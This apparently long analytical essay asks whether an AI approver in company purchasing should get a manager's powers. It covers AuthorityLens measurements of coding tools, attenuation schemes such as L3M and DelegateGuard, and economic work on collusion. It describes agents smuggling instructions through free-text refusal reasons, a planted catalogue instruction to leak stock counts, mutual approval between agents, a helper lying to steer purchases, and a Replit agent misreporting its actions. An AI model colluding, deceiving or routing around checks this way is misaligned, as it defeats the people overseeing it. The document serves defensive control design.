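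The company can also limit how much information the supervisory agent can send. Eisenach and colleagues do this for untrusted web pages. A separate agent reads the page and may answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear", so at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information can pass from the page to the agent that acts. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. The bound assumes that the timing of the answer reveals nothing. A supervisory agent that could approve, escalate or refuse for one of eight listed reasons would have ten possible replies, so its reply could carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. A free-text reason of 200 characters could carry up to 1,600 bits at eight bits a character, enough for an instruction. However, the purchasing agent doesn't learn from a fixed reason such as "quantity too high" what quantity would be acceptable.

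A supervisory agent that can create other agents can control requests without influencing the existing agents. It can create a purchasing agent, tell it what to request and approve the request, so that one agent makes every decision even though two took part.

### Counting who has to act together

Chen and colleagues developed AuthorityLens, published in September 2026, to measure which participants in a system can cause which outcomes. An outcome is a result, such as a deleted file, whichever tool produced it.

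In their example, a bank owes a client compensation, and the outcome is the money reaching the client's account. In the first version, the case handler has no access to payments, so nobody can pay the client. In the second, the case handler can make the payment alone. In the third, the case handler may only request a payment and a payment reviewer may only approve one, so the client gets the money only if both take part.

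For each outcome, AuthorityLens finds the groups of participants that can bring it about and in which every member is needed. The case handler alone is such a group in the second bank, while the third bank has one made up of the case handler and the payment reviewer. Software that only applies fixed rules, such as a policy gate, does not count as a participant.

Three measures follow from these groups:

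- System Authority is the share of listed outcomes that the system can bring about.
- Authority Separation is the number of participants that each achievable outcome needs at minimum, averaged over those outcomes.
- Principal Authority measures one participant's authority. For each outcome, the participant scores 1/*d*, where *d* is the size of the smallest of these groups that includes it, or zero if none does. The measure is the average over all listed outcomes. ("Principal" here means any participant, human or AI.)

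Three outcomes in the purchasing example are a $320 toner order, an $800 desk order and a new name on the supplier list. The toner order needs the purchasing agent and either the supervisory agent or the controller. The desk order needs the purchasing agent and the controller. The controller can add the supplier alone. If nobody changes the permissions, System Authority is 1 and Authority Separation is (2 + 2 + 1)/3, or about 1.67. The supervisory agent's own authority is (1/2 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.17, compared with 0.33 for the purchasing agent and 0.67 for the controller.

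These numbers would be the same if the supervisory agent could also tell the purchasing agent what to request. Chen and colleagues normally treat assigning a task as preparation, so the toner order would still count as the work of two participants. AuthorityLens can show that an approver cannot act alone, but it cannot rule out that the approver is telling the other agent what to request.

### What the settings of coding tools change

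Chen and colleagues applied the method to 13 configurations of three coding tools: Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. Their list has 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of passwords, granting someone access or deploying new software. They inspected each tool's source code and ran operations in test environments. They supplied the reviewers' approvals themselves, so the results show what a system can do when a reviewer agrees but don't measure how often a reviewer would agree.

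| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | One participant is enough | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, reviewed by a person or by AI | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, building or planning mode | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, default with AI review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 |
| Gemini CLI, planning mode | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 |

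Switching Codex to full access makes only two more outcomes achievable, but 279 outcomes no longer need a reviewer, so the coding agent can bring about all 599 alone. A company that looked only at which outcomes were achievable would see almost no difference.

OpenCode's planning mode is meant for planning rather than making changes, and it blocks the main agent from using the ordinary editing tool. But the agent can still run commands and hand work to other agents, so it can bring about the same 537 outcomes as in building mode. In Gemini CLI, planning mode also removes the command line, which cuts the achievable outcomes from 552 to 76. As with OpenCode's editing tool, taking the order form away from a supervisory agent would achieve little if the agent could still email suppliers.

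The counts give every outcome equal weight, so reading a harmless file matters as much as deleting a database. They also include every reviewer as a full participant, however carelessly it approves, so Codex gets the same figures whether a person or an AI reviews its requests. If Chen and colleagues missed a way to bring about an outcome, the tools may need fewer participants than the table shows.

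### Duplicated and divided authority

A second supervisory agent adds a second check only if both supervisors have to approve each order. If either can approve alone, each has full approval authority, and a purchasing agent refused by one can try the other.

Requiring approval from both supervisors, rather than from either one, makes a large difference even when they are equally good. Suppose each misses 10% of bad orders and their errors are independent. If both must approve, 1% of bad orders get through. If either can approve and the purchasing agent tries both, 19% get through (1 − 0.9²), almost twice the 10% with one supervisor.

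AuthorityLens uses the original agent's score to distinguish adding a required reviewer from adding another agent that can act alone. An agent that can bring about an outcome alone scores 1. If a second agent can also do so alone, both score 1, but adding a reviewer that must take part reduces the first agent's score to 1/2.

The agents that coding tools create mostly duplicate the main agent's authority. Codex can start further assistants, each with the same authority as the main one. OpenCode's Explore helper is meant for searching code, but it can bring about all 537 achievable outcomes alone. Gemini CLI's AI reviewer does divide authority, lowering the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468 in the tool's most permissive mode.

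### The confused deputy

Workers can also misuse an approver's authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write to a system folder that contained the billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user, who had no permission to change the billing file, named it as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

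Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own permission for the folder (quoted in lecture slides from Aarhus University, 2023). According to the slides, extra checks in the compiler would not solve this, because users may have good reasons to write outside their own folders and the billing file is probably not the only sensitive one. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* gives a better remedy, in which the program that starts the compiler opens the debugging file itself and passes the compiler access to that one file. Users can then no longer use the compiler's wider permissions by naming a file.

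A supervisory agent with permission to save comments anywhere in the finance department's folder could become a confused deputy. A purchasing agent might ask it to save its comments in a file that is actually the supplier list. The company could prevent this by giving the supervisory agent access to a single comments file and using the purchasing agent's permissions for any other file named in a request.

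### Authority that can only narrow

Under the rule of attenuation, each agent in a chain can delegate all or part of its authority, but never more than it has. Macaroons, digital access tokens introduced in 2014, let each holder add conditions before passing the token on, such as "only until 5 p.m." or "only for toner", and later holders cannot remove them.

In L3M, an agent that creates another must request a set of permissions for it. The system refuses the request if any permission exceeds the creator's own. An agent can give permissions to the agents below it but never to itself, and a person grants the first set. An agent also lends part of its own computing budget to the agents it creates, so creating more agents does not increase the total budget.

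Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved that the rules on permissions hold for every record the agents can write. A child gains access to its parent's own files and mail, so the exact limit is the first agent's permissions plus any access gained this way. The proof does not cover permissions that a person grants later, or whether an agent uses its permissions sensibly. A separate proof about the budget covers a single batch of loans, but not later loans and repayments.

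*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) limits five things when one agent delegates to another: the purpose of the work, the kinds of data the agent may handle, the operations it may perform, where it may send data and how many further handovers are allowed. With each handover, the first four limits may stay the same or narrow, but the number of handovers left must fall. Software outside the models checks every action. If someone cancels an agent's authority, every agent below it in the chain loses its authority too.

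Suppose the controller lets a purchasing agent hand parts of its work to helpers. It asks one to compare toner prices, and that helper asks another to translate a foreign catalogue:

| | Purchasing agent | Price-comparison helper | Translation helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Office supplies | Toner | Translating toner catalogues |
| Data | Stock counts, delivery addresses, catalogues | Stock counts, catalogues | Catalogues |
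| Operations | Read, send, order, delegate | Read, send, delegate | Read, send |
| Destinations | Permitted suppliers, internal notes | Internal notes | Internal notes |
| Handovers left | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the catalogue contains a planted instruction to email the company's stock counts to a stranger. The translation helper might try to follow it, but the software will block the attempt because the helper is not allowed to handle stock counts or send anything outside the company. The helper also cannot create another helper, because it has no handovers left. The price-comparison helper could create one but could not let it place orders, because it cannot place orders itself. If the controller cancels the toner task, both helpers lose their authority, even if one has work waiting.

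The translation helper can still influence a purchase by lying, even if every permission works as intended. If it falsely reports that only the most expensive cartridge fits the office's printer, the purchasing agent may request that cartridge and the supervisory agent may approve it.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a related limit. Suppose a system decides whether to allow a message based on its sender, purpose, operation, data labels and destination, but not its content or length. If it allows a harmless message to a destination that outsiders can see, it must also allow a message with the same labels that contains a secret, because it cannot tell the two apart. In their tests of 45 attacked tasks, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 to nine. All nine came from code review, where the agents were allowed to post comments that outsiders could read.

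The same argument applies to a supervisory agent's refusals. If a gate lets the agent send free-text reasons without checking their content, the agent can also send instructions, so attenuation alone cannot prevent it from using a veto to command other agents. The company would need to limit the agent to a fixed set of reasons or check the text in some other way.

Attenuation also depends on the first set of permissions. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to that set, 30 of 45 simulated attacks succeeded, even though the software enforced every limit as written.

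### Agents that approve each other

The security firm Kovrr objects that agents can get around separation of duties by routing requests through each other. This objection is harder to answer when supervisory agents make their own requests. One supervisor could approve a second's software subscription, and the second could approve the first's. Each purchase would have a separate requester and approver, and AuthorityLens would count two participants, but neither agent would have much reason to refuse the other. People also trade approvals this way, but agents can do it hundreds of times an hour.

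One response is to ensure that the requester and the approver are different agents. In L3M, the system fills in the sender of every message, so an agent cannot approve its own request by posing as another agent. Two agents that run the same model could still agree too readily.

A company could also forbid any two agents from approving each other's requests. But this would still allow longer circles, such as A approving B's requests, B approving C's and C approving A's. It would be safer to rank all the agents and require every approver to rank above the requester. Each step from requester to approver would then go up in rank, so approvals could never form a circle. The highest-ranked agents would need a person to approve their requests.

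The remaining reply is that a person is the original source of every permission. If agents can only narrow the controller's permissions when passing them on, agents that approve each other's requests cannot gain more authority than she granted. In the purchasing example, they could still waste up to $5,000 a day between them if they shared the daily limit. Having a person grant the permissions limits the damage but doesn't make the approvals independent, and it offers little protection if she grants whatever the agents ask for.

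The purchasing example avoids most of this because its supervisory agent makes no requests. A company that wants its supervisory agent to buy things should send that agent's requests straight to the controller.

### Testing whether an approver has control

A company could begin by using AuthorityLens to check that its supervisory agent cannot bring about any outcome alone. It should look at the groups of participants as well as the scores, because reviewers with similar scores can have different powers. Codex's AI reviewer scores 0.457, and Gemini CLI's scores 0.450 in that tool's most permissive mode. Yet Gemini CLI's reviewer can act only jointly with other participants, while Codex's can bring about 134 of the 599 outcomes alone. Of these, 104 only involve reading, which a reviewer may need to do to check facts. The other 30 include changes to open command-line sessions and are harder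 to justify for an agent whose job is to approve or refuse.

The company would then have to measure the supervisory agent's influence on the purchasing agents. In a test where no order reaches a supplier, it could secretly tell the supervisory agent to steer as many lamp orders as possible to one of four similar suppliers, then measure how far that supplier's share rose. If each supplier normally received 25% of the orders, detecting a rise to 35% at the usual statistical standards would take about 330 orders with the secret goal and 330 without it.

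The favoured supplier's share is likely to rise somewhat, since the supervisor can refuse orders from the other three. A stricter test would give the supervisor a goal that no purchasing agent would pursue by itself, such as getting the office an aquarium. A supervisor with only a veto can only select from what the purchasing agents propose, so aquarium requests should be no more common than usual. If they are more common, the supervisor's instructions are reaching the agents, and the company should look for them in the refusal reasons, the stock summaries and any other text that the supervisor can write. If only the favoured supplier's share rises, repeated refusal is the more likely cause, and the company should send disputed orders to the controller sooner.

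The company should run both tests with free-text reasons and with fixed ones, and repeat them whenever it replaces either model. A supervisor that fails to get one set of purchasing agents to buy an aquarium might succeed with a more obedient set.

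## How far human supervisory hierarchies are a guide

The word "supervisor" suggests a line manager, who runs a team. Companies also employ controllers and auditors, who check spending in departments that other people run. The finance controller in the purchasing example does both jobs, because she also gives the agents their tasks. The table describes the more common kind of controller, who does not manage the people whose spending she checks.

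| Power | Line manager | Controller or auditor | Restricted AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve requests | Yes, up to a limit | A controller approves up to a limit; an auditor usually reviews afterwards | Yes, up to $500 an order and $5,000 a day |
| Set rules | For the team, within company policy | A controller often drafts financial rules; an auditor recommends changes | No |
| Assign work | Yes | Only to their own staff | No |
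| Assess and dismiss | Assesses the team and often has a say in dismissals | Reports what they find, but someone else decides what happens to the employee | No |
| Delegate further | Usually, within the manager's own limits | Usually, to their own staff | No |
| Answer for errors | Yes, with their job and reputation | Yes, and sometimes with a professional licence | No; the company and its employees answer |

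The AI supervisor has only one of the manager's powers, approval. It resembles the controller more closely, since neither can direct or dismiss the people or agents it checks. Research on how companies organise their checks is therefore a better guide than research on how managers lead teams. The resemblance to a controller is weakest in the last row of the table, and much of what makes human controls work depends on the feature in that row.

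### Why companies separate proposing from approving

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, explain why so many organisations have people whose job is to check others. They divide a decision into four steps:

- Initiation: someone proposes a use of the organisation's resources.
- Ratification: someone chooses which proposals go ahead.
- Implementation: someone carries them out.
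- Monitoring: someone measures how well people performed and rewards them accordingly.

The same people usually handle initiation and implementation, which Fama and Jensen together call decision management. They call ratification and monitoring decision control. They hypothesise that organisations separate management from control when the people who make decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences. A shopkeeper who orders too much toner pays for it herself, so she needs no one to approve her orders. A salaried office manager spends other people's money, so on this hypothesis someone else should approve the orders.

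The other part of the explanation is that in a large company, the people who know what each office needs work in different places, and passing everything they know to head office would take a lot of work. The company does better to let them propose and carry out purchases while others approve and monitor the purchases to limit abuse.

The purchasing example follows this pattern. The purchasing agents propose and place orders, the supervisory agent ratifies them, and the controller monitors. The supervisory agent therefore has only half of decision control.

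Fama and Jensen's separation of decision management from decision control applies to each decision, so the same person may manage some decisions and control others. It would therefore allow two supervisory agents to approve each other's requests, which limits its value as a safeguard.

AI agents bear none of the financial consequences of their decisions, so the case for separating proposal from approval is at least as strong for them as for employees. Fama and Jensen mainly have in mind managers who enrich themselves. An AI purchasing agent has no use for perks, but it may still overspend if its training rewards completed orders. A separate approver can catch overspending as well as it can catch theft, unless it has the same fault.

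Some organisations let the same people make decisions and check them. In law and accounting firms, the team that knows the client does both for most decisions about a case. The partners control the risk by sharing profits and liability, which gives each a reason to watch the others. A company can't control AI agents this way because they have no money to lose.

Fama and Jensen observe that large corporations, big partnerships, mutual funds and non-profits all separate these steps, and argue that competition tends to eliminate costly arrangements. This suggests that separation is worth its cost in human organizations. Their evidence does not measure how many errors separation prevents, and AI approvers have not been in use long enough for competition to test them in a similar way.

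### Barings

Fama and Jensen mention an auditing textbook rule that someone who sends out bills should not receive or record customers' payments. Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after it broke a similar rule. Nick Leeson ran trading at its Singapore futures business and also controlled the office that settled and recorded the trades. He hid his losses in account 88888, which he kept out of reports to London. The losses were about £208 million at the end of 1994 and £827 million two months later.

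Barings' internal auditors warned in 1994 that Leeson could start a transaction and have it recorded however he wished. They recommended that he give up the settlement work, but he still controlled it when the bank failed.

Barings also set limits for Leeson, who was not allowed to hold large unhedged positions (market bets with no opposite position to offset them) overnight. The limit failed because London checked it against records that he controlled. A $5,000 daily limit would fail the same way if the policy gate took the day's total from the purchasing agents. The total should come from the bank and the suppliers.

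One collapse doesn't show how often combined roles end in disaster, and managers in London also sent Leeson money without finding out why he needed it. He had human reasons to lie as well, such as keeping his job and his bonus. An AI agent has neither, but it can still give a false account of what it did, as the Replit agent did.

### When the checker sides with the worker

Separating two roles achieves little if the people in them collude against the company. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analyses this problem in an organisation with a principal, a supervisor and a worker. The 1986 revision became the standard reference on collusion in hierarchies.

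In his main example, a worker makes parts and a production engineer inspects a sample. The owner sees how many parts arrive but not how many are faulty, so she relies on the engineer's report. If she can observe every payment between the worker and the engineer, she can solve this by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which gives him no reason to lie, and cutting the worker's pay for each fault the engineer reports.

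Hidden payments from the worker to the engineer undo this. Suppose the sample contains five faulty parts and the worker loses $20 for each one reported. An honest report would cost the worker $100 and bring the engineer nothing. If the worker instead pays the engineer $40 to report no faults, the worker is $60 better off, the engineer is $40 better off, and the owner pays for faulty parts as if they were good.

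The owner could pay the engineer $20 for each fault he reports. But he might then invent faults, or he and the worker might agree in advance to pool their pay. Their combined pay would be the same whatever he reported, so the worker would have little reason to be careful. In Tirole's example, the engineer's report becomes worthless and the owner would not hire him. Hiring him is more worthwhile if the owner can later observe something related to quality, such as customers' returns, and tie his pay to it.

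Supervisors and workers who collude usually exchange favours, because money is easier to detect. Tirole cites studies by the sociologist Michel Crozier of two French state organisations, where foremen mostly sided with their workers. In return, the workers kept the workshop calmer and blamed higher management when things went wrong. Tirole describes part of his evidence as casual observation, and his examples show that such deals exist but not how common they are.

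Each side has to trust the other to return the favour, which is easier if they expect to keep working together. Tirole therefore suggests that organisations may want to move supervisors around, use outside auditors, or rely on fixed rules. He compares this with the anonymous review of journal articles, where the author and the reviewer deal with each other only once.

A company can apply this remedy much more thoroughly to AI agents by starting a new conversation for every request and hiding which purchasing agent made it, so that no relationship can form. The purchasing agents also have little to offer a supervisory agent, which gains nothing from a calm workshop. But a supervisory agent without a memory can't tell that one office has asked for toner three times this month, so the gate has to supply that fact.

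A human worker may have to bribe a supervisor to approve an order, but AI agents may not need a bribe. If developers reward both the worker and the supervisor in training for completed orders, both have an interest in approval from the start. Rotating supervisors doesn't help if the new supervisor is another copy of the old one. The company should judge a supervisory agent on whether its decisions were right and never on how many orders were completed.

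A worker might also pay a supervisor to stop checking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model and find that the principal can ignore it when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. That condition is plausible for an AI supervisor that can look up a stock count in seconds. But a supervisor may fail to check even when nobody has bribed it. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, for example, rarely checks facts for itself.

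Economists disagree about whether the danger of collusion is a reason to restrict supervisors. Tirole thinks this danger helps to explain bureaucratic rules, such as one that stops a foreman from excusing a worker's absence even when only he knows the reason for it. A policy gate that enforces a fixed price limit also leaves this kind of knowledge unused. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent collusion with workers, at least when collusion harms the whole organisation and some people know things that others do not. Tirole's argument therefore gives only limited support to narrow limits for AI approvers.

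### An approver that raised prices

An honest approver can also make purchasing worse. *The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan. The experiment covered 600 procurement officers in 26 districts, who bought everyday goods such as stationery for public offices. Government accountants had to approve the purchases before payment. These monitors checked the officers' spending but did not manage them, so their job was close to the supervisory agent's.

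Bandiera and colleagues randomly assigned the officers to four groups. One group received more autonomy, which included more cash to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents a monitor could demand. Another could earn bonuses for getting good value. A third received both, and the fourth carried on as before.

Autonomy alone reduced prices by 9% without reducing quality. At that rate, a $320 toner order would cost about $291. Bonuses had little effect on average.

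Giving officers autonomy reduced prices more under monitors who tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses worked only under monitors who did not delay, possibly because an officer with a slow monitor can do little to earn one.

Part of this result probably applies to AI. If a supervisory agent blocks many good orders, buying better purchasing agents will not help much, so the company should test the supervisor and purchasing agents together. But an AI approver can answer within seconds, which removes the kind of delay that mattered in Punjab. It could still cause delays by refusing good requests or asking for unnecessary evidence.

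Other parts of the human evidence may not apply to AI supervisors. The officers in Bandiera and colleagues' study spent more time on procurement when they had more autonomy, but an AI agent's effort need not depend on who makes the final decision. Aghion and Tirole's model is hard to apply to software for the same reason. Bandiera and colleagues also relaxed the controls without abolishing them, and studied simple goods whose prices they could compare. Czech officials who gained discretion over larger contracts used some of it to favour firms with anonymous owners.

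VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the experiment, suggests giving officials more freedom and checking purchases rigorously afterwards. That would suit an order of toner, which the company can return, but not a payment to a fraudulent supplier, because an audit a month later might find the fraud too late to recover the money.

### When a delegate may delegate

Suppose the supervisory agent tries to save computing time by passing each approval decision to a smaller model. Under a long-standing rule of agency law, which governs people who act for others, an agent may not pass on a task that requires the agent's own judgement unless the principal consents. Consent can be explicit, or it can follow from the customs of a trade, the nature of the work or an unexpected emergency. An agent may usually pass on purely mechanical tasks, such as delivering a document.

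The English case *De Bussche v Alt* (1878) shows why there are safeguards besides consent. A shipowner told his agent to sell a ship for at least $90,000, and agreed that the agent could appoint a man called Alt to sell it in Japan. Alt bought the ship himself for $90,000 and resold it for $160,000. Although Alt had been properly appointed and had respected the price limit, the court made him hand the profit to the owner because he was both the owner's agent and the buyer.

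The law does not normally treat software as an agent in this sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, regards computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The rule therefore applies first to the finance controller. The company gave her the authority to judge spending because it trusted her judgement, so she should get its consent before letting a model exercise part of that authority. A policy like Toronto Metropolitan University's, which restricts signing authority to employees, would not give her that consent.

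Attenuation alone would allow the supervisory agent to pass all of its $500 authority to the cheaper model. Under the agency rule, the agent could look up a stock count, which is mechanical, but could not let another model decide. If the company wants a cheap model to make the easy decisions, as in the first stage of Anthropic's auto mode, people should choose that model and test it.

### What Google DeepMind's framework borrows and changes

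In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind try to adapt ideas like these to software. They propose a framework for agents that pass tasks to other agents or to people, but they report no experiments, so the framework still needs to be tested.

The span of control, one of several ideas taken from research on organisations, is the number of subordinates a manager can supervise well. For AI, the corresponding question is how many agents a person can oversee without too much fatigue and too many errors. Adding supervisory agents doesn't remove this limit, because somebody has to oversee them too.

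In aviation, a co-pilot may not dare to point out a mistake when the captain far outranks them. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar reluctance in AI agents that training has made too eager to agree. If a supervisor mistakenly refuses a good request, for example, a purchasing agent might drop it when it should supply the missing facts.

Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate follows without thinking. Current models follow almost any instruction that their safety training doesn't rule out, so when a task passes from agent to agent, a misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain with it. They want agents to stop and question an ambiguous request even if it seems safe.

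Tomašev and colleagues' treatment of permissions differs more from normal company practice. An employee may hold the same signing authority for years, whereas they would give an agent access to sensitive systems only for the duration of a task. They would cancel that access automatically if the agent's reputation score suddenly fell or monitoring software detected suspicious behaviour. As in DelegateGuard, the cancellation would also reach every agent further down the chain. They add "meta-permissions", which control what permissions an agent may give to others, because an agent can be competent at a task without being able to judge which other agents are. The supervisory agent in the purchasing example would have no meta-permissions.

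Their approach to liability follows agency law more closely. If one agent hires a second and the second hires a third, the second is responsible to the first for the third's mistakes. For long chains, they suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for renewed authority.

Software owns nothing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent should put down a deposit before it starts work and lose the money if it fails. This could work between companies, since the agent's owner would lose the deposit. It would not work inside one company, because the supervisory agent's deposit would be the company's own money.

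An agent could manipulate its reputation score by accepting only easy tasks, and one owner could manipulate scores by creating many agents that appear unrelated. A supervisory agent could likewise acquire an excellent record by approving thousands of routine toner orders. That record would be weak evidence of how it would handle an unusual contract, so a company should keep separate records for different kinds of request.

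Tomašev and colleagues also warn that if AI agents handle all the routine work, people will see only the difficult cases and lose the experience they need to judge them. They suggest deliberately giving people some routine tasks. In the purchasing example, the controller could decide ten of the 200 daily requests herself, which would take half an hour at three minutes each. If she decided them before seeing the supervisory agent's answers, she could also regularly compare its judgement with her own.

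### Fear of consequences, copies and records

Human approvers have personal reasons to be careful. Fama and Jensen give the example of outside directors, board members whose main job is elsewhere. The role may pay little, but a serious failure would damage their reputation as people who can control a business. A supervisory agent has no career to protect. Its developer has a reputation, but one customer's loss on office furniture would hardly affect it.

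The company could make the controller answer for the supervisory agent's mistakes. That gives her a reason to be careful, but only if she can do something about the mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which a person without real control is present mainly to take the blame. A controller who answers for 200 decisions a day but never has time to examine any is close to that position. She needs time to check a sample of the decisions and the power to suspend the agent if the sample looks bad.

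Copies of one model create a different kind of risk from human approvers. Suppose a fake $500 invoice has a 10% chance of fooling any one approver. If a fraudster sends it to 20 people who judge independently, on average two will approve it and the company will lose $1,000. If the fraudster sends it to 20 copies of a model that always agree, the average loss is also $1,000, but the company has a 10% chance of losing $10,000 and a 90% chance of losing nothing. Real models vary from run to run, so their risk would fall somewhere between these two cases.

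If the fraudster has access to the same model, he can also practise on it, whereas he has no copy of a human controller to practise on. He can try 50 different invoices and send only the one that works. If each had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 99.5%. He probably doesn't know the company's exact instructions, which would make his practice less reliable.

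Copies are easier to correct, though. Once the company understands the trick, it can change the instructions for all 20 at once. With 20 employees, it would have to explain the problem to each of them, and some would forget.

AI approvers can also leave better records than human managers. A manager explaining last month's approval has to rely on memory, and may defend the decision because it was hers. A company can rerun an AI approver's request a hundred times with one fact changed, such as ten printers instead of one. The results are better evidence of what influences the approver than the approver's own explanation. To rerun the same decision later, the company has to save the request, everything else the approver read and the exact model version.

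### Testing the human model

Human safeguards that remove a power apply most directly to AI. An agent that cannot edit the payment records cannot falsify them, whatever its motives. Safeguards that depend on fear of dismissal need a replacement, such as regular testing. A second signature depends on two people noticing different problems, so a company that replaces both people with AI should use agents that don't miss the same bad requests.

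It is less clear whether combining powers harms an AI supervisor's judgement as much as a person's. A manager who assigned a task may approve the resulting purchase because refusing it would mean admitting that her plan was bad. An AI supervisor has no pride to protect, but models tend to be more lenient towards actions presented as their own.

A trial could compare four groups: human supervisors who only approve requests, human supervisors who also assign the work, and AI supervisors in each of those two roles. Each group would receive planted bad requests, as in the earlier trial of approvers.

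Suppose that assigning the work raised people's false approval rate from 10% to 15% but left the AI supervisors' rate at 10%. Detecting that difference at the usual statistical standards would take about 1,250 bad requests in each arrangement. If 5% of all requests were bad, each arrangement would need 25,000 requests, or 125 working days at 200 a day. The real number would be higher because requests that reach the same approver are not fully independent.

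If combining the powers did similar harm to human and AI supervisors' decisions, companies would have good reason to apply the human rule to AI. If it did no harm to the AI supervisors' decisions, the case for giving them a manager's powers would be stronger, although they could still spread mistaken instructions. The organisers could also test Tirole's explanation of collusion by varying whether the AI supervisors remember earlier requests and whether they run on the same model as the purchasing agents. If false approvals rose when the supervisors remembered earlier requests, long relationships would be a problem for AI as well. If they rose only when the models matched, the company should use different models for the supervisors and the purchasing agents.

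The people in the trial would have to be employees doing their real jobs, because paid testers would have no career at stake.
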